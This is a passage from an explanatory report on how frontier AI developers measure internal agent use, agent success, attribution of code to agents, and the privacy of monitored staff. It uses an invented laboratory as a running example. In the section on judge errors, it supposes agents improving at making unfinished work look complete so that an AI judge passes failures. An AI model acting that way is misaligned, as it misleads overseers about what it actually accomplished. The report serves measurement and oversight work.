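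The median also doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users spend. If the invented laboratory's 40 researchers had the same spread as OpenAI's in August, the 20 lightest users would account for at most about $12,000 a day and the four heaviest for at least $28,000. Because a few people would account for so much of the laboratory's total, it could double without any change in the median. Averaging shares across employees also gives too little weight to the heaviest users. In June, OpenAI reported that its coding agent, Codex, accounted for more than 85% of output tokens for the average employee but 99.8% across the company, since people who use Codex tend to use far more tokens.

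OpenAI uses "researcher" here, as in its experiment counts, to mean anyone in its research organisation. Suppose ten of the 40 people in the invented laboratory are managers who never use an agent. The median for all 40 would then fall only a third of the way up a ranking of the other 30 by agent use, so it would understate typical use among people who run experiments. If the ten were instead infrastructure engineers who ran agents all day, the median would overstate that use. A company could remove the ambiguity by publishing a median for each job.

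### Why 3.1 agent-workdays is not a threefold speed-up

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 agent-workdays into 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human workday. A single agent that never stopped would supply 24 of those hours. The average could thus come from about one agent per researcher running day and night, or from three running during office hours. It could also come from a minority running many more. By June, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of Codex use were already generating over 60 agent-hours a day, or 7.5 agent-workdays.

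None of this reveals how much the agents got done. In an hour, an agent might write code that would take a person a day, or it might retry the same broken command. Let $w$ be the value of an agent-hour relative to an hour of a researcher's work. If researchers keep working as before, each workday of human labour comes with 3.1 agent-workdays, and total labour is

$$L = 1 + 3.1w$$

times what it was. If an agent-hour is worth exactly as much as a researcher's hour, the laboratory has 4.1 times the labour. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and compute matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so it would roughly double. If an agent-hour is worth a tenth of a researcher's hour, the rate rises by only 14%. If it is worth two hours, the rate rises 2.7 times. The log contains no estimate of $w$, so 3.1 is compatible with all of these.

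Even the middle case is generous, because it ignores the time researchers spend supervising agents and treats agent labour as useful for every part of the job. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what its agents wrote. It also expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its usage metrics.

### Sorting sessions by research activity

To learn what the agents were doing, a company needs the transcripts as well as the totals, because the transcripts contain the researcher's requests and the agent's actions. There are too many for people to read, so companies have a model label them. OpenAI uses Epoch AI's six-phase taxonomy, which is based on O*NET, a long-established system for classifying work.

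| Phase | What it covers | Example from experiment 412 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing the new data ordering over other ideas |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning the comparison with the old ordering |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the script that reorders the data |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Launching both small models and watching for failures |
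| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Checking whether the gain is real |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing the case for a larger test |

OpenAI applied the taxonomy to its coding agents' tokens from January to August 2026. Every category grew. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably afterwards.

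Weighting by tokens probably makes planning look less important than it is. A researcher can decide which of two ideas to pursue in a few hundred tokens, while an agent that watches a training run overnight may write hundreds of thousands. Also counting sessions, or the minutes the researcher spends, would show whether planning was rare or just brief. A long session may move through several phases, so it is better to label each part separately.

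Even perfect labels wouldn't show what share of all research involves AI, because the log leaves out work that people did without AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes to measure how much AI research is done by AI. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each task on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

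By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% and fully autonomous in none. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time involved, and "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. That definition may help explain the steep rise, because a task's whole weight can move into the "led" group when Claude's share of it grows from slightly under half to slightly over half. Claude's average share of the work could have grown much more gradually.

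### Judging how long a task would take and whether the agent succeeded

The model that sorts the transcripts can also estimate how long each task would have taken a skilled person. It then judges whether the agent succeeded and whether the researcher had to step in.

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Excluding assisted work lowers the success rate substantially. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention.

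Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Another Claude model judges the sessions, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting that caused the crashes, which would normally take two to three days.

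Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% can't be used to rank the two companies' agents. Anthropic grades tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI grades them by how long they would take a person. The figures also come from different months, staff and judges.

Success also varies greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models. The other 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after one correction from a researcher, though Udinmwen (2026), in an article for TechRadar, describes all of them as failures.

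Because of these differences, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If a laboratory delegated only these two types of work and its agents succeeded at the rates OpenAI found, the overall rate would be 36% with monitoring at a fifth of the tasks and 52% with monitoring at half. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. A company can correct for this by calculating the rate separately for each type of task and combining the rates in fixed proportions. It could also give new agents a set of old tasks, although they might do better on those just because the answers are already in the company's code.

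Judge errors can create a false trend too. Let $s$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Then

$$\text{reported rate} = ts + f(1-s)$$

With $s = 0.30$, $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$, the reported rate is 42.5%, well above the true 30%. If the agents improve to a true rate of 40%, the reported rate rises to 50%. But it would also rise to almost 50% if the true rate stayed at 30% and the agents got better at making unfinished work look complete, so that the judge passed 30% of failures instead of 20%. To tell the two apart, people need to check a random sample of transcripts and re-estimate $t$ and $f$ every month, not just when the company introduces the judge.

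OpenAI's September analysis also excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 35 clearly succeed, 25 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The published rate would be 35 out of 60, or 58%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 75%. A company should publish the number of uncertain cases next to the success rate.

A judge may also favour models like itself. Anthropic tested for this in a related study, starting with 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was told how the session ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposals of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been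 strong, and the judge preferred the models only about 20% of the time. This shows that the judge didn't always favour AI, though a milder bias could still have added a few points to each figure.

The estimates of task length have been checked less, and OpenAI calls its own "directional rather than exact". In a sample of individual Codex customers, it estimated that 25.6% had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. This measure is sensitive to errors because each request adds another chance of a mistake. If the judge wrongly put 1% of short requests above eight hours, someone who made 100 short requests would have a 63% chance of being counted by mistake. The share of requests above eight hours would be less sensitive to such errors.

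### Use that the log cannot show

Usage logs don't capture all of AI's influence on research in a usable form. A researcher might drop a bad experiment after a short exchange with a chatbot, or bring an idea from that exchange to a meeting where a colleague takes it up. Other records sometimes contain traces of this influence. In 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people.

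Companies mostly fill the gap by asking staff how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, asking them to compare their output with Mythos Preview to their output without AI. The median answer was four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes the less valuable work that people take on once AI makes it quick.

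METR designed a survey around this problem, asking 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 separate questions about speed and value. Speed means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value means how much more useful the person's work is overall. Suppose a researcher spends 15 days of a 20-day month on core experiments that would take 30 days without AI, and the other five on data dashboards that would also take 30. The researcher has done 60 days of work in 20, a threefold gain in speed. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as two days of core work, the month's work is worth 32 days of core work, a 1.6-fold gain in value.

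The survey shows a similar gap. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's polls think about the tasks they now do with AI, which would raise their estimates.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in an earlier METR trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

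Another way to estimate AI's effect on output is to ask people what they would give up for it. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with the agents is as good as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by at most about 1/0.6, or 1.7. The true multiple is probably lower, since a team that loses 40% of its people usually loses less than 40% of its output. This is far below Anthropic's fourfold estimate, although the OpenAI respondents may have been comparing frontier agents with older agents rather than with none.

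METR recommends that AI companies survey enough people and ask them about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may give more grounded answers than the people doing the work. Managers who approved the spending may have their own reasons to think it paid off, so asking both groups and publishing the answers separately would be useful.

These weaknesses matter most when a company uses a survey as evidence about safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic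 had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its staff surveys for the models of that period had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single answer shifts the result by more than five percentage points.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. When it assessed Anthropic again between August and October, it again had staff surveys, but this time it could compare them with internal performance data, compute and staffing records, and about 15 interviews, as Lorica describes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

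## Joining usage records to experiments, training runs and released models

Surveys can measure how much staff think AI helps them, but not which experiments it contributed to. Finding that out requires joining records across systems, so each system has to store an identifier that the next one also stores, from the agent's session through to the released model. Different teams usually build these systems for different purposes, so someone has to add the missing identifiers.

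### From a session to a released model

Experiment 412, the invented laboratory's test of a new data ordering, needs five links to reach a model.

| Link | Identifier that carries it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Session to code change | Session number stored with the commit | Session 8841 → commit 3f9a |
| Code change to experiment configuration | Commit hash stored in the configuration | Commit 3f9a → configuration 412-b |
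| Configuration to run | Configuration number stored by the job scheduler | Configuration 412-b → runs 9070 and 9071 |
| Run to accepted change | Experiment number stored in the acceptance record | Runs 9070 and 9071 → experiment 412 → change 58 |
| Accepted change to model | Change number listed in the model registry | Change 58 → June core training run → next released model |

The first link depends on Git, the most widely used system for tracking versions of code. Git gives every commit a hash, an identifier computed from the commit's contents. An agent can write its session number into the commit's message, but the number is easily lost. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text and that Cursor, another coding tool, lets them turn it off. Teams also often squash commits when they merge them, which combines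 several into one with a new hash and may discard the old messages.

One fix is to keep the link outside the commit message. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that stores the link in a Git note, a short text attached to a commit without changing its hash. When a developer rewrites a commit, a small program on their machine automatically attaches a new note to the new version. That program doesn't run when the hosting site squashes commits, so a laboratory would also have to copy the session number to the new commit there.

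Software is poor at identifying agents' commits after the fact. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits in 1,226 public repositories and tested whether detectors could still tell agents' work from people's. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits. At that share, the best detector would flag about 88 of every 1,000 commits, but only 29 of those would be from agents, and it would miss another 30 that were. In a company where agents write most of the code, a smaller share of the flags would be wrong, but a detector with the same error rates would still miss about half of the agents' commits. Horikawa and colleagues recommend recording authorship at the time of the commit, in a form that survives squashing.

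Copying code can also break the link between an AI session and a commit. If a researcher pastes a script from a chat window into an editor, the commit has no session number and looks handwritten. If a team shares an account, the commit still has a session number, but it can be traced only to the team. The log should therefore record the person who started each session as well as the account.

A configuration is the file of settings for an experiment, including which data and which version of the code to use. The link from configuration to code fails when a researcher launches a run with uncommitted edits, because the stored hash then points to code that differs from what ran. The launch tool can prevent this by saving a copy of the code it runs. The next link, from configuration to run, is probably the most reliable, since software creates both records. It mostly fails when someone restarts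 a crashed run under a new number or overrides a setting by hand.

The link from run to accepted change is the weakest because it depends on people. Engineers may rewrite a promising change from scratch for the core training code, and the new commits then contain no trace of the experiment. People also share ideas in conversation. Suppose researcher 17 mentions the new ordering over lunch and researcher 31 builds a better version of it. The commits then connect the accepted change only to researcher 31's sessions.

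Requiring a field that lists the experiments behind each acceptance would recover some of these links. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which developers link session logs to the numbered issue for the work. An issue number can remain usable even after the code is completely rewritten. AI-written summaries of those logs sometimes obscured how the agent had made its decisions, which is a reason to keep the original logs.

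The last link, between an accepted change and the model, fails if the team drops the change partway through the core training run and nobody updates the registry.

### What Google, Meta and Anthropic have joined

Google built a system of this kind well before coding agents existed. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs* (Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, 2020) describes InSession, which combines logs from more than 100 tools. It groups a developer's actions into one session if they happen on the same day, within 10 minutes of each other, and concern the same task. It identifies the task from codes such as the number of a proposed code change or the label of the workspace where the developer is editing.

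The workspace label exists before the proposed change does, so InSession can attach the earlier hours of coding to the change when the developer submits it. A research laboratory could copy this by numbering an experiment when someone writes down the hypothesis, instead of when the first run starts.

Jaspan and colleagues checked the logs against one-day diaries kept by 25 engineers. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement was 0.81 for reviewing code and 0.69 for writing it, but only 0.45 for development work as a whole. Some engineers used tools that InSession didn't cover, some did two things at once, and some forgot to fill in the diary. They also found that logging when developers switched to and from the review tool added about two hours a week per engineer to measured review activity because the logging was better, not because engineers reviewed more.

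Meta measures the active time that an engineer spends on a diff, its name for a proposed code change. *What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm, which assigns each commit to the work session just before it, then uses version-control records to find the commit's diff. It leaves out work that never leads to a commit. A second rule adds a few minutes of earlier activity in tools that don't use commits. The method covers more than 95% of eligible diffs, and its accuracy averaged over 90% against screen recordings of about 20 diffs. It understates the time when people write code in an unsupported editor and paste it in.

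Meta's rule works because a person has only one window in focus at a time, but several agents can work at once. Researcher 17 had four running at once on 3 March, and a commit at noon could have come from any of them. A laboratory therefore needs explicit session numbers for agents. It could still use Meta's method to measure staff time, which the sceptic and the colleague need to know to settle their dispute.

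Anthropic has published a result for the first link only. As of May 2026, it attributed more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase to Claude. Anthropic says that its attribution pipeline has gaps and that some of the remaining lines were generated automatically, not written by hand. Both would make the figure too low. For example, if 82 of 100 merged lines came from Claude and 8 from ordinary code generators, Claude's share of the other 92 would be 89%.

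Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated that AI writes 90% or more of the company's code, but they include scripts and experimental code. The gap between that count and one limited to merged code used to be much larger. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated the AI-written share at about 50% of merged lines, and probably closer to 90% if the count included every useful script, even single-use ones.

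Authorship also depends on how the company treats edited code. Tracybot keeps the agent as author if the developer's version scores at least roughly 0.75 on a measure of similarity to the original. Some of the people who evaluated it found a choice between human and agent too simple. Counting lines also gives no credit for other kinds of help. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from public software projects. In 25% of sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for things like understanding code or finding bugs. A laboratory that links sessions to experiments only through lines of code would miss this help, including troubleshooting, which OpenAI's researchers say agents are especially good at.

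### Units, overlapping links and time windows

All three companies' methods stop at code. To go further, a laboratory has to decide what one row of its joined data represents.

| Unit | What the join needs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-week | A code for the researcher, and dates | Includes chats and reading that leave no code | Doesn't show which work the AI helped with |
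| Project | A project code on sessions and experiments | Can cover teamwork and long delays | Projects are few and very different |
| Single change | The whole chain of identifiers | Shows which sessions fed which result | Misses ideas that travel without an identifier |

Beller and colleagues favour comparing single code changes (diffs) where it is practical, because the same engineer can then appear on both sides of a comparison, which removes differences between people. They note that this makes little sense for a tool that changes someone's whole way of working, since nobody can switch back and forth between diffs. For such tools, they compare groups of engineers while still measuring each diff. Coding agents seem closer to this second kind of tool, because a researcher who learns something from an agent one day will still know it the next, when working without one.

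The safest choice is to store links at the level of sessions and individual changes. An analyst can add these up by week or project later, but can't recover the detail from weekly totals.

The links will often overlap, because one session can feed several experiments and one experiment can draw on many sessions. Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously link sessions to committed code in only 47.7% of cases, and restricted some analyses to those. This is reasonable, but these cases may well involve simpler work than the rest.

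Careless joins also count the same work more than once. Researcher 17's session used 0.82 agent-workdays, including subagents. If the session contributed to two experiments, an ordinary database join produces two rows that add up to 1.64 agent-workdays. If it contributed to a sweep of 100 runs and the analyst joins it to each run, the total is 82. The laboratory should keep the links in a separate table, with one row for each pair of session and experiment, and count each session's time only once in any total.

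Smaller units of AI use reduce the overlap. Some tools link a line of code to a whole session, which may cover several unrelated tasks. Others link it to a single prompt, which may be only "go ahead". Tracybot groups the prompt that changed the code with the planning prompts before it. For Claude Code and Codex, which don't separate planning from building, Albu and colleagues include up to five earlier prompts that changed no files.

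The time window also affects the estimated return on agent use. Experiment 412 used an agent in March, but its result didn't enter a core training run until June. The laboratory's agent running time rises fivefold between January and August, which at a steady rate means doubling about every three months. Dividing June's accepted changes by June's agent time therefore gives about half the return per agent-hour that dividing them by March's agent time would.

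A window of a week or two between session and result might suit completed experiments, while accepted changes need several months. Longer windows catch more real links but also more coincidences. If a researcher uses an agent every day, every experiment will have a session in the week before it, whether or not that session contributed. A laboratory should use timing only where identifiers are missing, and label those links as guesses. It should also treat recent sessions as pending, because an August session that hasn't led to an accepted change by September may still do so.

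### The invented laboratory's joined table

A simple comparison doesn't need the whole chain. In July, the invented laboratory's 40 researchers completed 360 experiments. An analyst ranks the researchers by agent running time, calls the top 20 heavy users and the other 20 light users, and adds each person's experiment count and compute budget. The unit is the person-month, so the analyst needs only a researcher code and the month to join the records.

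| Compute budget | AI use | Researchers | Experiments per researcher | Total experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Heavy | 15 | 14 | 210 |
| Large | Light | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Small | Heavy | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Small | Light | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| **All** | **Heavy** | **20** | **12** | **240** |
| **All** | **Light** | **20** | **6** | **120** |

Heavy users completed 12 experiments each and light users 6, a raw ratio of 2.0. Most heavy users also had large compute budgets, so this ratio isn't yet an estimate of what AI contributed.

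### Match rate and missing links

The raw ratio also depends on how complete the records are. The match rate is the share of experiments, or of sessions, that the join connects. Suppose 288 of July's 360 experiments link to at least one session, a match rate of 80%. The other 72 may have involved no AI, or their records may have lost an identifier. An analyst who labels all 72 "no AI" could put some AI-assisted experiments in the comparison group.

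It is better to label the 72 experiments with no matching usage record "unknown" and ask researchers about a random sample of them. If 16 of 24 sampled experiments used AI, then about 48 of the 72 probably did. This would raise the estimated share of AI-assisted experiments from 80% to 93%, though a sample of 24 leaves a lot of uncertainty.

Match rates fall quickly as a chain gets longer. If each of the five links from session to model works 90% of the time, and failures are independent, 59% of chains (0.9⁵) are complete. A laboratory can raise the rate by accepting looser evidence, such as any session in the previous month, but many matches will then be false. People therefore need to check a sample of the matches as well as the misses.

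Missing links do the most damage when some results are more likely than others to go unlinked. In the SWE-chat data, the logging tool doesn't save a session if the user abandons all of the agent's work. The saved sessions averaged a success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were missing and deserved a zero, and 51.2 if 30% were.

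*AgentLogs* (2026) avoids this selection by including sessions whatever their outcome. It links 635,886 sessions on GitHub's cloud agent platform to pull requests, automated workflow runs and users. A frontier developer can do the same if its analysts keep sessions without a commit, since its usage log also covers failed sessions. Even complete commit records omit errors that someone caught and fixed before committing the code, as *Between the Commits* (2026) points out.

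A tracker can also miss a larger share of one group's experiments than another's. It probably misses more of the light users' experiments, because they run more of them by hand. If the invented laboratory's tracker missed a fifth of the light users' experiments and none of the heavy users', the light users actually completed 7.5 each instead of 6, and the ratio would be 1.6.

### Errors in measured AI use

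Random errors in measured AI use have a more predictable effect, which is to make the relationship between use and output look weaker. Suppose each additional agent-workday in a month really goes with 0.30 more completed experiments. This is the true slope. The log doesn't measure use exactly, because some sessions end up under the wrong account and some tools don't report. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured use that comes from real differences between researchers:

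$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of true use}}{\text{variance of true use} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the variance of true use is 7 and the variance of the error is 3, reliability is 7/10 = 0.7. The errors put some people who used little AI among the apparent heavy users, and the reverse. They spread out the measured values without adding any experiments, so the line through the data becomes flatter:

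$$\text{observed slope} = \lambda \times \text{true slope} = 0.7 \times 0.30 = 0.21$$

Ten additional agent-workdays would actually be associated with three more experiments, but the estimate from the data would be only 2.1. Assigning researchers to the wrong groups also makes the difference between groups look smaller. Suppose logging errors had misplaced three of the 20 researchers in each of the invented laboratory's groups, and those researchers were otherwise typical of their true groups. With everyone in the right group, the averages would be about 13.3 and 4.7 experiments, a ratio of 2.8 instead of 2.0.

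An analyst who knows the reliability can divide the estimated slope by it to recover the true slope, but the reliability is hard to find. The analyst can measure use twice, for example with the agents' own logs and with records from the servers that run the models. If the errors in the two measures are independent and about equally large, the correlation between the measures equals the reliability. The errors won't be independent if both records use the same shared accounts. Google's 0.69 for coding measures how well logs and diaries agreed about when people were coding, so it can't serve as the reliability, which is the share of the variation between people that is real.

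The formula for the flatter slope holds only if the errors are unrelated to both true use and output. If the log misses 30% of everybody's use, ten real agent-workdays appear as seven. The three additional experiments are then divided by seven instead of ten, and the slope rises from 0.3 to 0.43. The slope will also be too steep if heavy users move first to new tools that the log doesn't yet cover, because the measured gap in use between them and everyone else will be too small.

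Linking errors that vary with research output can create an apparent relationship between AI use and output where none exists. Suppose successful and failed experiments each take ten agent sessions, but researchers tag sessions more carefully when the experiment succeeds. If the join finds nine of the ten sessions for each success and five of the ten for each failure, successful experiments will appear to have used almost twice as much AI. Collecting more months of data won't fix this, because the same tagging habits will affect every month. To avoid it, the laboratory would have to tag sessions automatically as they start, before anyone knows how the experiment will turn out.

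## Protecting the staff who are measured

A laboratory that tags every session when it starts avoids the bias towards successes, but it also records everything a researcher tried and abandoned. Once an analyst links these records to code and experiments, the records describe the researcher as well as the research.

### What a joined record reveals

A year of entries in the invented laboratory's usage log shows when researcher 17 usually starts work, how often they work at night and which weeks they were away. Linking those entries to the experiment tracker also shows how many of the researcher's ideas failed, how long they took to notice each mistake, and how they would rank among all 40 researchers.

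Ranking staff by completed experiments would be misleading as well as intrusive, because the ranking would mostly reflect how many chips each person had. In July, the 15 researchers with small compute budgets and little AI use completed 4 experiments each, while the 15 with large budgets and heavy use completed 14.

Transcripts reveal much more than times and counts, because people now ask AI the questions they used to ask colleagues. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. One estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. Others admitted that they didn't know Git or Linux very well, that their skills as software engineers were fading, or that coming to work felt like putting themselves out of a job. They chose to tell an interviewer these things, but someone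 who types them to an agent may have them logged under their name without having made that choice.

Transcripts can contain sensitive material, such as half-formed research ideas, a question about an illness, or a draft message objecting to a manager's decision on safety. Most research ideas fail, and a researcher who expects someone to count the failures may stick to ideas that are likely to work, which tend to be less interesting.

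### Why removing names isn't enough

Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes that only a separate key-holder can reverse. This stops a casual reader from looking up a colleague, but people in a laboratory generally know who did what. Suppose the joined table shows the code R-58 next to experiment 412, which tested a new data ordering. Everyone in the laboratory knows who proposed that ordering, so anyone who sees the table can tell whose code R-58 is and read all the other rows with that code. The more milestones the analyst joins to the log, the easier it is to identify people this way.

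Small specialist teams are easy to identify even without codes. If the invented laboratory has eight teams, three levels of seniority and two offices, there are 48 possible combinations for 40 people, and many researchers would be the only person with their combination. A jump in agent use under an unfamiliar project code could also reveal to the rest of the company that a secret project with six staff exists.

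Totals can also reveal how many experiments one person completed. In July, five researchers with large compute budgets but little AI use completed 60 experiments in total. If four of them add up their own experiments and get 52, they can work out that the fifth completed 8. Two overlapping totals can reveal the same information. If one report gives 360 experiments for all 40 researchers and another gives 347 for the 39 who aren't on a temporary contract, readers can work out that the one who is on a temporary contract completed 13.

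### How research data becomes personnel data

A company that collects usage data to study research may later find it useful for a dismissal or an investigation. OpenAI's *U.S. and Canada Privacy Policy for Employees, Applicants, Contractors, and Guests* (2023) lists staff use of its systems and software among the data the company collects, along with summaries of employees' abilities and performance that it infers from other data. The permitted purposes include workforce analytics, workplace investigations and enforcing company policies. OpenAI promises to notify staff before using their data for an unrelated purpose, and to ask for consent, when the law requires it. It also says it doesn't use the data for automated decisions, but it reserves the right to change the policy without prior notice and may have done so since February 2023.

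The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how the company investigates leaks. When a news article reveals something about OpenAI's internal operations, the security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It identifies files and channels that contain the information and shows who had access. The account comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. A table of who worked on which experiment, and when, would make this kind of search easier.

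The largest dispute of 2026 was at Meta. In April the company announced its Model Capability Initiative, software that recorded employees' computer use to teach AI models how people use menus and keyboard shortcuts. Computing's *‘Very dystopian’: Meta to track employee keystrokes to train AI systems* reports that it captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and periodic screenshots. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the software covered hundreds of websites, including GitHub and Slack, and US staff couldn't opt out.

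*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta told employees it did not use the data for any other purpose. Many still feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme, and Meta began letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

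Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the programme's suspension on 22 June. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended in mid-September and that the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. It hasn't explained how it used the data or whether it trained any models on them.

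Meta's programme collected keystrokes and screenshots as training data, which is more intrusive than keeping a usage log to measure research. But Meta suspended it because access controls failed, and a table linking AI use to research results is just as vulnerable to that failure. A promise to use the data only for a stated purpose does little to protect staff if everyone can open the file.

ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue* (2026) reports on a lawsuit filed in July by 26 of the roughly 8,000 employees Meta had selected for layoffs. They allege that the company chose people partly by using keystroke and activity data, dashboards of AI token use, and performance rankings that algorithms helped produce. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, and they argue that people on leave can't accumulate these scores. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people,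 not AI, made the decisions.

Whatever the court decides, leave distorts this kind of data. Someone away for half of July will probably complete about half as many experiments. The invented laboratory could divide each person's count by the days they worked, but it would have to add absences to the table, and a long absence may reveal an illness or a pregnancy. The personnel department could supply only the number of days worked, without the reason for any absence. It would be safer still not to produce scores for individuals, particularly where appraisals include targets for AI use.

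### What monitoring does to people and their work

Companies often justify monitoring by saying that it improves performance, but the evidence for this is weak. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied (−0.10), slightly more stressed (0.11) and slightly more likely to engage in counterproductive behaviour (0.09), such as wasting the company's resources. Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress.

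Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, had earlier combined 73 samples covering 17,512 people. They found a larger correlation with stress, 0.19, and one of 0.05 with performance overall, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Performance on people's main tasks was slightly better under monitoring, at 0.11. The purpose of the monitoring may matter. The correlation with performance was 0.16 when employers monitored for safety or administration and −0.07 when they gave no reason, although the uncertainty ranges of the two overlap. Stress was higher for every purpose with enough studies to test, but none of the studies of monitoring for staff development had measured it. Employees took a more positive view of monitoring that was more transparent and less invasive. (These figures come from an early version; the final one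 is *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023).)

It's unclear how well any of this applies to AI researchers. Siegel and colleagues note that field studies of monitoring have concentrated on call centres, and they cite a laboratory study in which undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites older studies closer to research work, in which people under surveillance were less creative and solved problems less well. Siegel and colleagues also found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen monitoring's effects on satisfaction and stress. I therefore wouldn't treat all logging alike, since a log that never shows managers individual records involves neither targets nor feedback.

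 Logging of that kind is probably less harmful than the monitoring in most of these studies.

Monitoring can also make the data less accurate. If researchers who are wary of being monitored use a chatbot on a personal phone instead, the log will understate their AI use. Differences in recorded use would then partly reflect how much researchers trust their employer.

### What the law requires

Staff in Europe generally have stronger legal protection than staff in the United States. This matters to American developers too, because several employ people in Britain and the EU.

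The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including pseudonymised records if the company can get hold of the key. Article 5 requires a company to have a lawful basis for using personal data, to be open about it, to collect no more than it needs and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. It must also state its purposes in advance and can't later use the data for an incompatible one. The article makes some allowance for research and statistics, but this doesn't extend to moving data from a research study into a disciplinary file.

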